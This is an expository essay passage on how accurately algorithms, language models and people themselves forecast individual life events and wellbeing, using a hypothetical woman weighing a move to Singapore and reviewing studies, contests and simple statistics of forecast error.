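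LifeSentence can also predict the rest of a recorded life, which is 23 years on average. About 63% of the event types that appeared in either the predicted or the actual life appeared in both. When it was given the type of event that would happen and had to predict only the timing, it was off by 4.2 years on average. Predictions this accurate could be useful to a pension fund, but the average error is more than twice as long as the two years Mara would spend in Singapore.

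Liu and colleagues did not compare LifeSentence with the people whose lives it predicted. People could probably predict many events in their own lives at least as well as an algorithm, since someone in the last year of an apprenticeship knows when it ends, and someone planning a wedding knows the date. People may be worse than an algorithm at predicting events they would rather not think about, such as divorce or serious illness.

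Predicting a person's wellbeing takes more than predicting the events in their life. If an algorithm correctly predicted that Mara would divorce within two years, it would still have to predict whether she would be miserable or relieved.

### Forecasting public events

The strongest recent evidence that AI systems can forecast well comes from questions about public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

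Given such rapid progress, algorithms may not remain as poor at predicting lives as they were in the Challenge. Some of the same skills would help with Mara's decision. A good forecaster starts from how often something happens in general and adjusts for the details of the case. An assistant could do that with figures on how people fare after moving abroad. It could also forecast public matters that affect her future, such as whether her employer is likely to close its Singapore office.

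Yet there are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to one person's wellbeing. Most of the evidence about a public event is in news reports, statistics and other people's analysis, which an AI system can read as fully as a professional can, whereas much of the evidence about Mara's future is known only to her. The professionals were also mostly outsiders to the events they forecast, so a tie with them shows that AI systems can match well-informed outsiders. The assistant would be compared with Mara, who has inside knowledge of her own life.

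A tie also doesn't show how accurate either side was. If an event depends mostly on chance, the best human and the best machine will both forecast it badly and score about the same. Lundberg and colleagues' interviews suggest that much of what happens to an individual is like this, at least in forecasts made several years ahead.

Forecasters of public events can also learn quickly from their mistakes. Within months, developers can test an AI system on many questions with clear answers and find out which changes improve it. Checking the assistant's forecast of Mara's satisfaction in Singapore would take two years and produce only one answer, which might reflect a chance event such as a flooded flat. If she stayed at home, no one could check that forecast.

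## How well algorithms predict a person's wellbeing

Researchers have also tested algorithms on life satisfaction itself, using data on more than a million people. Usually, the algorithm uses a person's other answers to a survey to estimate how she rated her life in the same survey, which is easier than forecasting a future rating.

### Estimating life satisfaction from other survey answers

Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used representative surveys from Germany, the UK and the US to compare ordinary linear regression with machine-learning methods. Linear regression gives each fact about a person a weight and adds up the results, while the machine-learning methods can also pick up more complicated patterns. The best of these methods was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors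 left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained each method on 80% of the respondents and tested it on the other 20%.

The researchers first used the variables that are standard in wellbeing research, such as age, income, health, employment and marital status. Then, for one wave of each survey, they added nearly everything else respondents had reported, for a total of 67 variables in the American data and about 450 in each of the other two surveys. They left out mental health and any other direct question about wellbeing, such as how happy people were.

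| R² on held-out data | Standard facts, regression | Standard facts, gradient boosting | All variables, regression | All variables, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Machine learning raised R² by at most 0.03. Oparina and colleagues point out that adding information about people's health to a regression often raises R² by a similar amount, 0.02 to 0.04. These are small gains, so the comparison mainly shows that any one kind of information contributes little.

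Adding more variables helped much more, roughly doubling R² whichever method the researchers used. They concluded that an R² of about 0.30 is the most anyone can achieve with surveys like these. Which variables are included seems to matter more than how many. In the US, 67 variables gave a higher R² than about 450 did in the UK, although the two surveys also measured life satisfaction differently.

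These scores are about twice the 0.15 that algorithms achieved for caregivers in the Fragile Families data, but those algorithms were forecasting six years ahead. Oparina and colleagues' models estimated people's current life satisfaction from current facts about their lives, such as whether they had lost a job or their health limited what they could do. To forecast Mara's rating in two years, an assistant would first have to predict facts like these, and its mistakes would make the forecast worse. An R² of 0.30 is therefore probably too optimistic for a forecast based on the same kind of data.

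Some of the best predictors may partly measure wellbeing itself. In the UK, worrying a lot and feeling very relaxed were two of the top three predictors. The survey treats these as personality traits, but someone having a terrible month might both describe themselves as a worrier and rate their life low.

An earlier version of the study, *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), also tested how well the methods estimated people's feelings. In the American data, R² was between 0.42 and 0.46 for negative feelings on the previous day, and between 0.26 and 0.30 for positive ones. The measure of negative feelings included pain, which may be one reason it was easier to predict from facts about health. An assistant might therefore be better at recognising that someone is suffering than at judging how much they are enjoying themselves.

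### What an R² of 0.30 means for one person

Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who guessed the average for everyone would then have a typical error of 2 points. An R² of 0.30 cuts the squared error by 30%, which leaves:

typical error = 2 × √(1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.7 points

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 times the typical error, or about 3.3 points either way. An estimate of 6 for Mara would therefore be compatible with any rating from about 2.7 to 9.3. Ratings stop at 10, so the errors can't follow a bell curve exactly, but the range would still cover most of the scale.

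The same model would pick the more satisfied of two randomly chosen people about 68% of the time. A charity deciding which of 10,000 households to contact first could use it to reach more unhappy people than it would by choosing at random. The charity can tolerate many individual mistakes, but if the assistant is wrong about Mara, its correct predictions about other people don't help her.

### How much of the answer anyone could predict

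Some of this error arises because people don't answer the question consistently. If someone rates their life at 7 today and 6 two weeks later, although nothing important has changed, a model that gives the same estimate both times must be wrong at least once.

Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, measured this inconsistency by interviewing 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the women's two ratings of life satisfaction was 0.59. For their feelings over a day, recorded in a diary, it was 0.64.

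Oparina and colleagues used the figure of 0.59 to estimate the highest R² that any model could reach. They treated each rating as the sum of a person's underlying satisfaction and a chance element, such as a passing mood. If the chance elements in the two interviews are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings equals the share of their variance that comes from underlying satisfaction:

0.59 = variance of underlying satisfaction ÷ variance of ratings

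Even an algorithm with perfect information about everyone's underlying satisfaction could not predict the chance element, so its R² could not exceed 0.59. An R² of 0.30 is about half of that maximum (0.30 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.51). The table shows the size of the errors at each level of accuracy, again assuming a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Estimate based on | R² | Typical error | 95% of errors fall within |
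|---|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 0 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Standard facts | 0.14 | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Nearly all survey answers | 0.30 | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Perfect information about underlying satisfaction | 0.59 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

So even a perfect forecaster would often miss Mara's rating by a point or more. But Mara presumably cares about how satisfied she really is, not about the chance element in her answer. The ratings have a variance of 2² = 4, and underlying satisfaction accounts for 0.59 × 4 = 2.36 of it. A model with an R² of 0.30 explains 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 of that 2.36 and leaves 1.16 unexplained. Its typical error in estimating underlying satisfaction is therefore √1.16, or about 1.1 points. This is a fairer measure of the model's accuracy than 1.7 points, but it is still slightly more than the whole improvement Mara expects from moving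 to Singapore.

The figure of 0.59 comes from a small study, and other estimates are higher. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites work by Lucas and Donnellan, who used four large national surveys and estimated the average reliability of a single life satisfaction question at 0.72. On that estimate, an R² of 0.30 would be only 42% of the predictable variance.

The method also treats any real change between the two interviews as chance, which makes ratings look less reliable than they are. But some people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which has the opposite effect. A passing mood can also sometimes be predicted. An assistant that had read Mara's messages that morning might correctly guess that she would give a low rating, but this would not help it advise her about the next two years.

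Measuring wellbeing with several questions reduces random error. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier reliability estimates of about 0.8 for a widely used five-question scale, compared with about 0.6 for a single question. The longer scale would therefore allow a fairer test of an assistant's forecasts.

Krueger and Schkade thought the measures were probably reliable enough for much research, particularly for comparing group averages. Random error largely cancels out across a thousand people, but it can easily hide a one-point difference for one person.

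Their result also provides a benchmark for the algorithms. Predicting a woman's second rating from her first gives an R² equal to the square of the correlation, 0.59² ≈ 0.35. This is slightly higher than Oparina and colleagues achieved with hundreds of facts about each person, although the samples were very different. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* reports a correlation of 0.66 between people's scores on the five-question scale and their scores six years later, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.44. The longer scale is easier to predict because it is more reliable, but 0.44 is still high for a six-year forecast based on one score.

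An assistant could therefore forecast Mara's satisfaction fairly well by asking how satisfied she is now and predicting a similar answer. A more complicated model would have to be more accurate than this to justify its complexity. Oparina and colleagues didn't test whether theirs was, because they deliberately excluded other ratings of wellbeing.

### Language models

Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about people's lives, so they might be able to estimate life satisfaction without training on survey ratings. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, using World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model a profile of each person that included income,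 health, religion, values and how much freedom the person felt they had.

On average, the four language models' predictions were between 1.57 and 1.80 points away from people's actual ratings. Ordinary regression had a smaller average error, 1.37 points, but it was fitted to other respondents' ratings, which the language models were not given. A company that has such ratings would have made more accurate predictions with regression than with any of the four models.

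The language models made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree, as did the models in the Fragile Families Challenge.

The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and perceived freedom when predicting life satisfaction. They underestimated how much countries differ, missing the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute these errors partly to training text that comes mostly from rich countries, and partly to the models' reliance on how often ideas appear together in writing. For instance, people write a great deal about education as a route to success, but education is only weakly related to life satisfaction once researchers account for income and health.

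These models were fairly small even when the study came out, and newer ones may well be more accurate. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Each model received a profile of each person without any rating of happiness or life satisfaction, and predicted the person's rating as a whole number from 1 to 10.

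All six models predicted ratings that varied less than people's actual ratings. Within income groups, the actual ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points, compared with 1.64 for Gemini's predictions (24% lower) and 0.86 to 1.02 for those of the other five models (53% to 60% lower).

Those figures don't show that Gemini was the most accurate. A good forecaster's predictions should vary less than the outcomes, because a sensible forecaster stays close to the average when the evidence is weak. If people for whom a model predicts a 6 really do average 6, and the same holds for every other prediction, then:

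standard deviation of predictions = √R² × standard deviation of ratings

The predictions of a model with an R² of 0.30 should vary about 45% less than the ratings (√0.30 ≈ 0.55). A reduction of 60%, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, would be right for a model with an R² of 0.16. Gemini's reduction of 24% would be right only for a model with an R² of about 0.57, close to the limit implied by Krueger and Schkade's data. Unless Gemini was almost that accurate, its predictions differed more between people than its accuracy justified. Powdthavee found that regression also reduced the variation, so the reduction is not specific to language models.

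He doesn't report how close each model's predictions were to individual people's ratings, so we can't tell from his study whether the newer models are more accurate than those from 2025. If ratings follow a bell curve with the standard deviation in his data, 2.17, guessing the average for everyone would give an average error of about 1.7 points. By this rough standard, the best of the 2025 models were slightly better than guessing the average, and the worst was slightly worse.

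The newer models described groups well. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average, though they somewhat overestimated the difference. They also correctly predicted that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer people. Mill called generalizations like these general presumptions. A model can get these right and still be badly wrong about a particular poor person, especially because poor people's ratings vary so much.

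An assistant that had worked with Mara for years could have far more information about her than these profiles contain. Powdthavee cites research in which more detailed personal information restored much of the missing variation between people. He also switched off step-by-step reasoning in three of the models, which may have made their predictions worse. So these results are a poor guide to how well an assistant could do at best, but they show that general knowledge about people is not enough to predict one person's wellbeing well.

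Some published figures sound much more impressive. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports that language models predicted life satisfaction with about 93.5% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of people the models put in the right category, so it isn't comparable with R². It can also be high because most people fall into one category, as with the predictions of violent crime. The models' AUC of about 0.885 is better evidence that they could tell the categories apart. But separating satisfied people from dissatisfied ones is much easier than predicting whether Mara will be at 6 or 7.

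### Models of one person's daily life

All these models learn patterns from many people and use them to predict one person's wellbeing. If Mara's happiness depends on unusual things, such as having whole days alone, a model of the average person will miss them. Beck and Jackson (2022) avoided this problem in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences* by building a separate model for each person.

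Researchers had students at an American university fill in short surveys on their phones several times a day. The students reported their feelings, behavior and situation, and whether they had felt lonely, procrastinated or studied in the past hour. The researchers trained a model on the first three-quarters of each student's reports and tested it on the rest. From each report, the model had to predict the student's answers in the next one, about four hours later.

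| What the model predicted | Average accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 87% | 0.70–0.76 |
| Procrastination | 82–83% | 0.69–0.70 |
| Studying | 77–79% | 0.63–0.68 |

The high accuracy for loneliness is again partly misleading, because a student who is rarely lonely is easy to predict. The AUC is more informative. Here it measures how well a model distinguished a student's reports of loneliness from their other reports, and 0.70 to 0.76 is respectable.

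The models also differed greatly between students. Some of the best models used only the student's feelings and behaviour, some used only her situation, and most used both. A rule such as "people are less lonely when they are with friends" could therefore be right on average but useless for predicting a particular student's loneliness.

The 104 students in the analysis completed an average of 57 surveys each, so the researchers tested a typical model on only about 14 reports. This is too few to judge how well the method worked for any one student, though the averages across students are more reliable. The researchers excluded another 85 students who had answered too few surveys. Many people would probably not answer so many questions, but an assistant that could infer some of the answers from messages and calendars would need to ask fewer.

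This kind of model is best suited to repeated choices. If Mara tends to feel lonely on evenings after working from home, her assistant could learn this within a few months and suggest going to the office. But she has never lived in Singapore, so a model trained only on her own past has no examples of how she feels there. To forecast that, the assistant would have to go back to using data on what happened to other people.

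### Satisfaction with a relationship, and how it changes

Researchers have been much more successful at estimating people's satisfaction with their romantic relationships. Joel and colleagues (2020) applied machine learning to data on 11,196 couples from 29 laboratories. People's judgements about their own relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was and how much they appreciated them, explained about 45% of the variation in their current satisfaction, and adding their partner's judgements did not improve the estimates.

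This is much better than the 30% for life satisfaction, but people's judgements about a relationship may mostly restate how satisfied they are with it. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) analysed 34 common measures of relationships in two studies with 3,439 Americans. A single factor, how positively people felt about the relationship overall, accounted for most of what the measures had in common. For example, if a man is happy with his partner but can't remember how often she hugged him last week, he may assume she hugged him often. If so, a model that uses his answer to predict his satisfaction is largely using his satisfaction to predict itself.

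Joel and colleagues found that changes in people's satisfaction with their relationships were largely unpredictable from what they had reported about themselves and those relationships. Someone deciding whether to stay with a partner needs to predict that change, since she already knows how satisfied she is now.

Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, used the personality traits of 192 people to predict the quality of their relationships four years later, and explained 37% of the variation. This is not necessarily better than the results above, because they predicted how good the relationships would be, not how much they would change. An easily contented person may be happy with her partner both at the start and four years later, so her personality can predict the later rating without predicting any change. The 37% figure is also imprecise,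 because the study included only 192 people.

Oparina and colleagues found a similar pattern for life satisfaction in the earlier version of their study. Using several years of data from the German and British surveys, they separated each person's average circumstances from how much they differed from that average in a given year. Nearly all the most important predictors were averages. The main exception was whether health problems limited what someone could do, since a year of unusually bad health also helped to predict their satisfaction. The models therefore mostly distinguished people whose lives generally went well from people whose lives didn't, and relied much less on what made one year better than another for the same person.

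Some of this difficulty comes from the ratings. A change in life satisfaction is measured as the difference between two answers, and each answer includes some random error. With a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.59, the error in one answer is typically about 1.3 points. The error in the difference is typically 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.8 points, even if the person's underlying satisfaction has not changed. If Mara's life in Singapore really were 1 point better, she could easily still rate it as worse.

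## The person's own forecast compared with the algorithm's

Mara expects to report a rating of 8 in Singapore, and her assistant forecasts a 6. To find out which kind of forecast is usually more accurate, researchers would need many people in her position. Each person and the algorithm would forecast the same rating for the same date, before anyone knew the answer, and the researchers would score both forecasts against the rating the person later reported.

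Very few studies compare people's forecasts of their own wellbeing with an algorithm's. Researchers who study affective forecasts usually don't test an algorithm, and those who study algorithms usually don't ask people what they expected. Powdthavee, for example, had language models estimate how people had already rated their lives, which involved no forecast by the people themselves. No published study seems to have compared people's forecasts of their own life satisfaction several years ahead with an algorithm's. The existing evidence concerns moods a few hours ahead, single events, relationships, jobs and births.

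### Mood a few hours or a day ahead

In *Forecasting Feelings* (1997), Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues had 30 people predict their moods at the start of each day and week for two weeks, and rate their actual moods every evening. The predictions were better than chance but explained less than 10% of the variance in daily mood. Some people were much more accurate than others.

This figure isn't comparable with the higher R² of about 0.30 that algorithms have reached for life satisfaction. The algorithms estimated how satisfied different people were at the time, while Totterdell and colleagues' participants predicted how their own moods would change from day to day. An algorithm might have done no better at predicting those changes.

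Takano and Ehring (2023), in *Affective forecasting as an adaptive learning process*, did test an algorithm on people's changing moods. They used a Kalman filter, a formula that updates its forecast each time a person reports how they feel. Liepelt (2025), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy Across Different Interval Lengths and Affective Valences*, a student thesis that partly repeats the study, explains that the filter divides its weight between the person's current feeling and its own previous forecast. In simplified form:

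new forecast = w × current feeling + (1 − w) × previous forecast

Suppose the filter predicted that Mara's happiness at noon would be 6, but she reports a 3 after a bad meeting. If w, the weight on her report, is 0.4, the forecast for the afternoon is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8. This weight should be high for someone whose bad moods last all day and low for someone who soon gets over them.

In two of Takano and Ehring's studies, 62 and 87 people repeatedly rated their feelings during daily life and forecast how they would feel one to three hours later. Their forecasts were less accurate than the filter's in both studies, by 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, the filter was more accurate than about two-thirds of the participants in the first study and slightly fewer in the second. In a third study, 91 people forecast their feelings one minute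 ahead, and the size of their errors did not clearly differ from the filter's.

People went wrong mainly by assuming they would keep feeling as they did at the time. *Daily Affective and Behavioral Forecasts in Romantic Relationships* (2015), a study of 200 couples, found the same tendency. The couples' forecasts of how they would feel the next day were somewhat accurate but depended heavily on how they felt on the day they made them.

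Takano and Ehring's studies come closest to a fair comparison of forecasts about feelings, and the algorithm was modestly more accurate. Liepelt found no significant difference in accuracy between the filter and 30 students who forecast their own feelings three and six hours ahead. But she had aimed for 68 students, and with only 30 she could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Takano and Ehring found.

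The filter uses only a person's past ratings, so it can't take account of an upcoming dentist's appointment, as the person can. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, 209 people forecast their feelings for the next day throughout one week, and another 69 forecast how they would feel about an unpleasant event they expected that day. They could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, and their errors about the exact level were small. Mara needs a similar skill to compare her two futures, although most people are far more familiar with dentist's appointments than with life in a new country.

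Forecasts can also influence the moods they predict. Totterdell and colleagues found that people's moods were more likely to improve when they expected them to, even after allowing for the day's hassles. Perhaps people who expect a good day do more to have one. If so, an assistant that told Mara she would be at 6 in Singapore might make that more likely.

### Life satisfaction five years ahead

A German survey has asked people how satisfied they are with their lives and how satisfied they expect to be in five years. Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields (2003), in *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction*, used the answers of 2,725 East Germans to see how well people predicted their life satisfaction after the country reunified in 1990.

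| Year of forecast | Average forecast for five years later | Average rating five years later | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | 0.93 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | 0.64 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | 0.33 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | 0.03 |

In 1991 East Germans were far too optimistic about their future wellbeing, especially those who were young, poorly educated or had children. By 1994 the average error had vanished. People had lowered their expectations as they saw what reunification was like, without waiting five years to find out how wrong their forecasts were. An algorithm would have had no earlier reunification to learn from, but one that predicted little change would probably have been more accurate than people in 1991. Its advantage would have been much smaller in 1994.

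Hannes Schwandt used the same survey to show that young people's forecasts are too high and old people's too low. *Unmet Aspirations* (2023) puts the average error at 9.8% at age 21 and −4.5% at 68. The pattern is similar for men and women and stable over time, so an assistant could correct for it. If a 21-year-old forecasts an 8, the assistant could lower it to a little over 7.

As with the students' exam forecasts, the correction would help individuals only slightly. If 21-year-olds' forecasts typically miss by 2 points and share a bias of 0.7 points, removing the bias would leave a typical error of about 1.9 points (√(2² − 0.7²)).

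Researchers could also use the German survey to make the missing comparison between people and algorithms. They could train an algorithm on some respondents and use it to forecast the others' ratings five years later, both with and without those people's own forecasts as input. The results would show whether the algorithm was more accurate than the people, and whether including their forecasts made it more accurate.

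### Learning from someone who has been there

People can also forecast an experience by asking someone who has had it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues had students predict how they would react to a five-minute speed date (25 students) or to being evaluated by a peer (88 students). Students who knew only how another student had reacted made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the event itself. Participants and independent judges wrongly believed that information about the event would be more useful. Gilbert said in The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* that people naturally want to know about an event, but that this isn't the best way to forecast their reaction.

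One stranger's reaction is about the simplest statistical forecast possible. It ignores everything distinctive about the person, yet it was more accurate than imagining the date. It may have worked because some dates are better company than others, which anyone who has met them can report. The chemistry between two particular people is harder to foresee. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable*, which applied machine learning to speed dating, concluded that compatibility is difficult to predict before two people meet.

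How much a stranger's report can tell Mara therefore depends on how much people agree. Suppose that 30% of the variation in enjoyment comes from differences between events that everyone notices, and the other 70% from personal taste and chance. The correlation between two people's reactions would then be 0.3, and one stranger's report could explain at most 0.3² = 9% of the variation in Mara's. The average of ten reports could explain more:

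0.3² ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 24%

Even thousands of reports could not explain more than 30%. To do better, the assistant would have to find people who resemble Mara in the ways that matter, and it might not be able to identify them.

A five-minute speed date is also a poor model for two years abroad. People who move to the same city get different jobs, flats and friends, so they probably agree less about what it is like than people who go on a speed date with the same person. Still, an assistant could easily collect reports from people who took similar posts and show them to Mara. The students in the experiment made the forecasts themselves, so the result supports giving people better information but offers little support for making the forecast for them.

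### Forecasts by roommates, parents and caseworkers

People who know someone well have some of that person's private information but don't hold all of the same hopes. The psychologists Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students, their roommates and their parents whether the students' dating relationships would last. Their two studies followed the relationships of 74 students for a year or more, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997). The students were the most optimistic and the least accurate. Their parents were more accurate, and their roommates were the most accurate. MacDonald and Ross thought the students focused too much on the good parts of their relationships, while observers also saw the bad parts.

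Macmillan Learning describes a survey in which 137 people applying for marriage licences correctly estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance of divorce at zero.

These are strong examples of people knowing the general odds and exempting themselves, but they are mostly evidence of bias. An overly optimistic student may still be able to tell a shaky relationship from a solid one, and a formula could use her knowledge while correcting for her optimism. Attridge, Berscheid and Simpson (1995) asked both partners in 120 dating couples to rate their relationship on 16 dimensions, then used the ratings to predict whether each couple would still be together six months later. Adding the second partner's ratings to the first's improved the predictions only slightly, perhaps because the partners mostly knew the same things.

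Outsiders aren't always more accurate than the person themselves. People tend to underestimate how long they will take to finish a task, but observers overestimate it by at least as much.

None of these studies included an algorithm, and a good one may not exist yet. Gordon, Thorson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that researchers still can't accurately predict whether or when a particular relationship will end. Mara might do better to ask a close friend than her assistant whether her marriage would survive two years in Singapore.

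*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts of whether the same unemployed people would find work within six months. The forecasts came from the jobseekers themselves, their caseworkers and a machine-learning model trained on administrative records. The jobseekers' and caseworkers' forecasts sometimes contained information that the model's forecasts did not. Frijters and colleagues cite a similar result for income, in which people's expectations helped predict their later earnings even after researchers accounted for everything else they knew about them.

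A person's forecast can improve an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate overall, because the person may know things that aren't in the algorithm's data. For example, a jobseeker may know that a former colleague has promised to call about a vacancy, while the records show only that she has been out of work for three months.

### The Dutch birth-prediction contest

The Dutch contest to predict births provides the most detailed evidence about what people's own statements add. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (*Births are difficult to predict*, 2026) asked researchers to use data ending in 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 models. These models used a survey with more than 30,000 variables, and the organisers knew whether 1,382 of the respondents had later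 had a child. In the second phase, 12 teams submitted 11 models that used government registers covering about 6 million people, which recorded their incomes, jobs, homes, relatives and neighbours.

Accuracy would have been misleading, as it was for violent crime, because only 22% of the people in the survey test had a child. The organisers instead used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified.

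F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the survey test, about 88 of the 395 people had a child. The best model predicted that about 64 would. It was right about 58 of them and missed about 30 others who had a child, so its precision was 91% and its recall 66%. Its F1 score was 0.76, where a perfect model scores 1.

The organisers compared the models with a forecast based on only two survey questions, which asked whether people expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one.

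| Forecast | F1 |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, partnership and existing children (survey) | 0.25 |
| People's hopes for a child within three years, taken literally | 0.62 |
| People's stated intentions, weighted by a simple regression | 0.64 |
| Best survey model, retrained without intentions | 0.65 |
| Best survey model | 0.76 |
| Best register model | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance (survey) | 0.86–0.94 |

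Only 38% of the survey models predicted better than the two questions. The regression did slightly better than assuming people would do what they said, because it adjusted for how often people carry out their plans. People who hoped for a child within three years were less likely to have had one by then than people who hoped for one within a year or two.

The F1 scores of the survey and register models aren't directly comparable, because only 15% of the people in the registers had a child, and F1 scores tend to be lower for rarer outcomes. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, only slightly above the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the register model, which was trained on about 4 million people.

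More sophisticated algorithms didn't beat decision trees, which both winning models used. A transformer trained on life histories and a language model fine-tuned on them each scored 0.57 on the registers, and most of the language model's success came from a decision-tree prediction that its developers had included in its input. The language model was a small one from 2024 that could process only about three pages on each person, so newer ones might do better. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since the register models improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people.

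Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating a population in which everyone knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it consistently. Predictions could then be wrong only because of chance differences in how long couples took to conceive, lost pregnancies or failed contraception. The estimated ceiling was 0.94 if failed contraception caused 1% of births and 0.86 if it caused 17%. The true ceiling is probably lower, because real people also change their minds and separate from their partners. Better data might close some of the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling, but nobody knows how much.

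Births are a favourable test of people's own forecasts because people partly control whether they have a child, and those who don't want one can usually avoid it. Of 337 women with partners who said they did not expect another child, only 12 had one within three years. Some respondents also knew a baby was due, because they or their partner were already pregnant when they filled in the survey. People have less control over their wellbeing, so they are probably worse at forecasting it than these results suggest. Mara, for example, can't simply decide to be at 8 after she moves to Singapore.

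### How much accuracy algorithms borrow

The best survey model scored 0.76 with people's intentions and 0.65 without them, which was about as accurate as the intentions alone (0.64). Another leading model, which used every survey variable from 2017 to 2020, fell from 0.71 to 0.54 when the researchers removed intentions. These scores are imprecise because the test included only 395 people, but a good part of both models' accuracy clearly came from what people had said about their own futures.

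Many other successful models also use people's own reports. Takano and Ehring's filter used only people's ratings of their own feelings. The models that estimated relationship satisfaction relied on what people thought of their partners, and the best estimates of life satisfaction used hundreds of answers people gave about their own lives.

An algorithm can still be more accurate than the person whose answers it uses. The filter forecast people's feelings better than they did because their current mood influenced it less. This is another example of Dawes's division of labour. It gives little support to the idea that an outsider knows Mara better than she knows herself, because the algorithm's data would include what Mill called her means of knowledge.

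An algorithm that gets its accuracy from what people tell it also depends on them continuing to report honestly. If Mara suspected that her assistant would use her doubts about moving to Singapore to keep her from going, she might stop mentioning them, and its forecasts would get worse. An assistant that reads her messages could find out that she is planning a baby or dreading a move without asking her, but it would still miss anything she hasn't written down.

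### When combining forecasts helps

Since people and algorithms have different information, a combination of their forecasts could be more accurate than either. Whether it is depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose Mara's forecasts typically miss by 2.0 points and her assistant's by 1.7, neither is biased on average, and the assistant takes the midpoint of the two. If r is the correlation between their errors, then:

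average squared error of the midpoint = (2.0² + 1.7² + 2 × r × 2.0 × 1.7) ÷ 4

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 points |
| 0.7 | 1.7 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points |

The midpoint of the two forecasts is more accurate than the assistant's own only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.69. If the assistant gave Mara's less accurate forecast less weight, combining them could help at any correlation below 0.85.

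For life satisfaction, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is unlikely to be close to zero. Both forecasts are compared with the same answer, which contains a chance element of about 1.3 points that neither forecaster can foresee. That shared error alone would produce a correlation of about 0.48, even if Mara's and the assistant's other mistakes were unrelated. The midpoint of the two forecasts would then miss by about 1.6 points, only slightly less than the assistant's 1.7. Measured against Mara's underlying satisfaction, the improvement would be somewhat larger, from about 1.1 points to just under 1.0.

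In the birth contest, Sivak and colleagues combined several of the best entries and got no improvement, because the models largely used the same data and made wrong predictions for many of the same people. But when they added the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. The registers contained facts that the survey lacked, and they covered so many people that the model could learn some patterns more precisely. Adding people's intentions to the other survey answers helped even more.

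Mara could look at the assistant's forecast and adjust it herself, but the experts who adjusted statistical scores often made them worse. A formula that includes her forecast as an input would probably be more reliable. To set the weights, its developers would need forecasts from many people who faced similar choices, along with their later ratings. Mara would also have to make her forecast before seeing the assistant's. Otherwise she might move towards its figure, and her forecast would add little new information.

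## Predicting what a choice would change

Mara's assistant forecasts a 6 if she goes to Singapore and a 7 if she stays, so its case against the move rests on the 1-point difference between the two. That difference is its estimate of the effect of the choice:

effect of moving = her rating if she moves − her rating if she stays

She can either go to Singapore or stay home, so nobody will ever observe how the choice changes her wellbeing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If she goes and reports a 6, the forecast for Singapore will look excellent. But she might have reported a 5 at home, in which case the assistant was wrong to advise against going.

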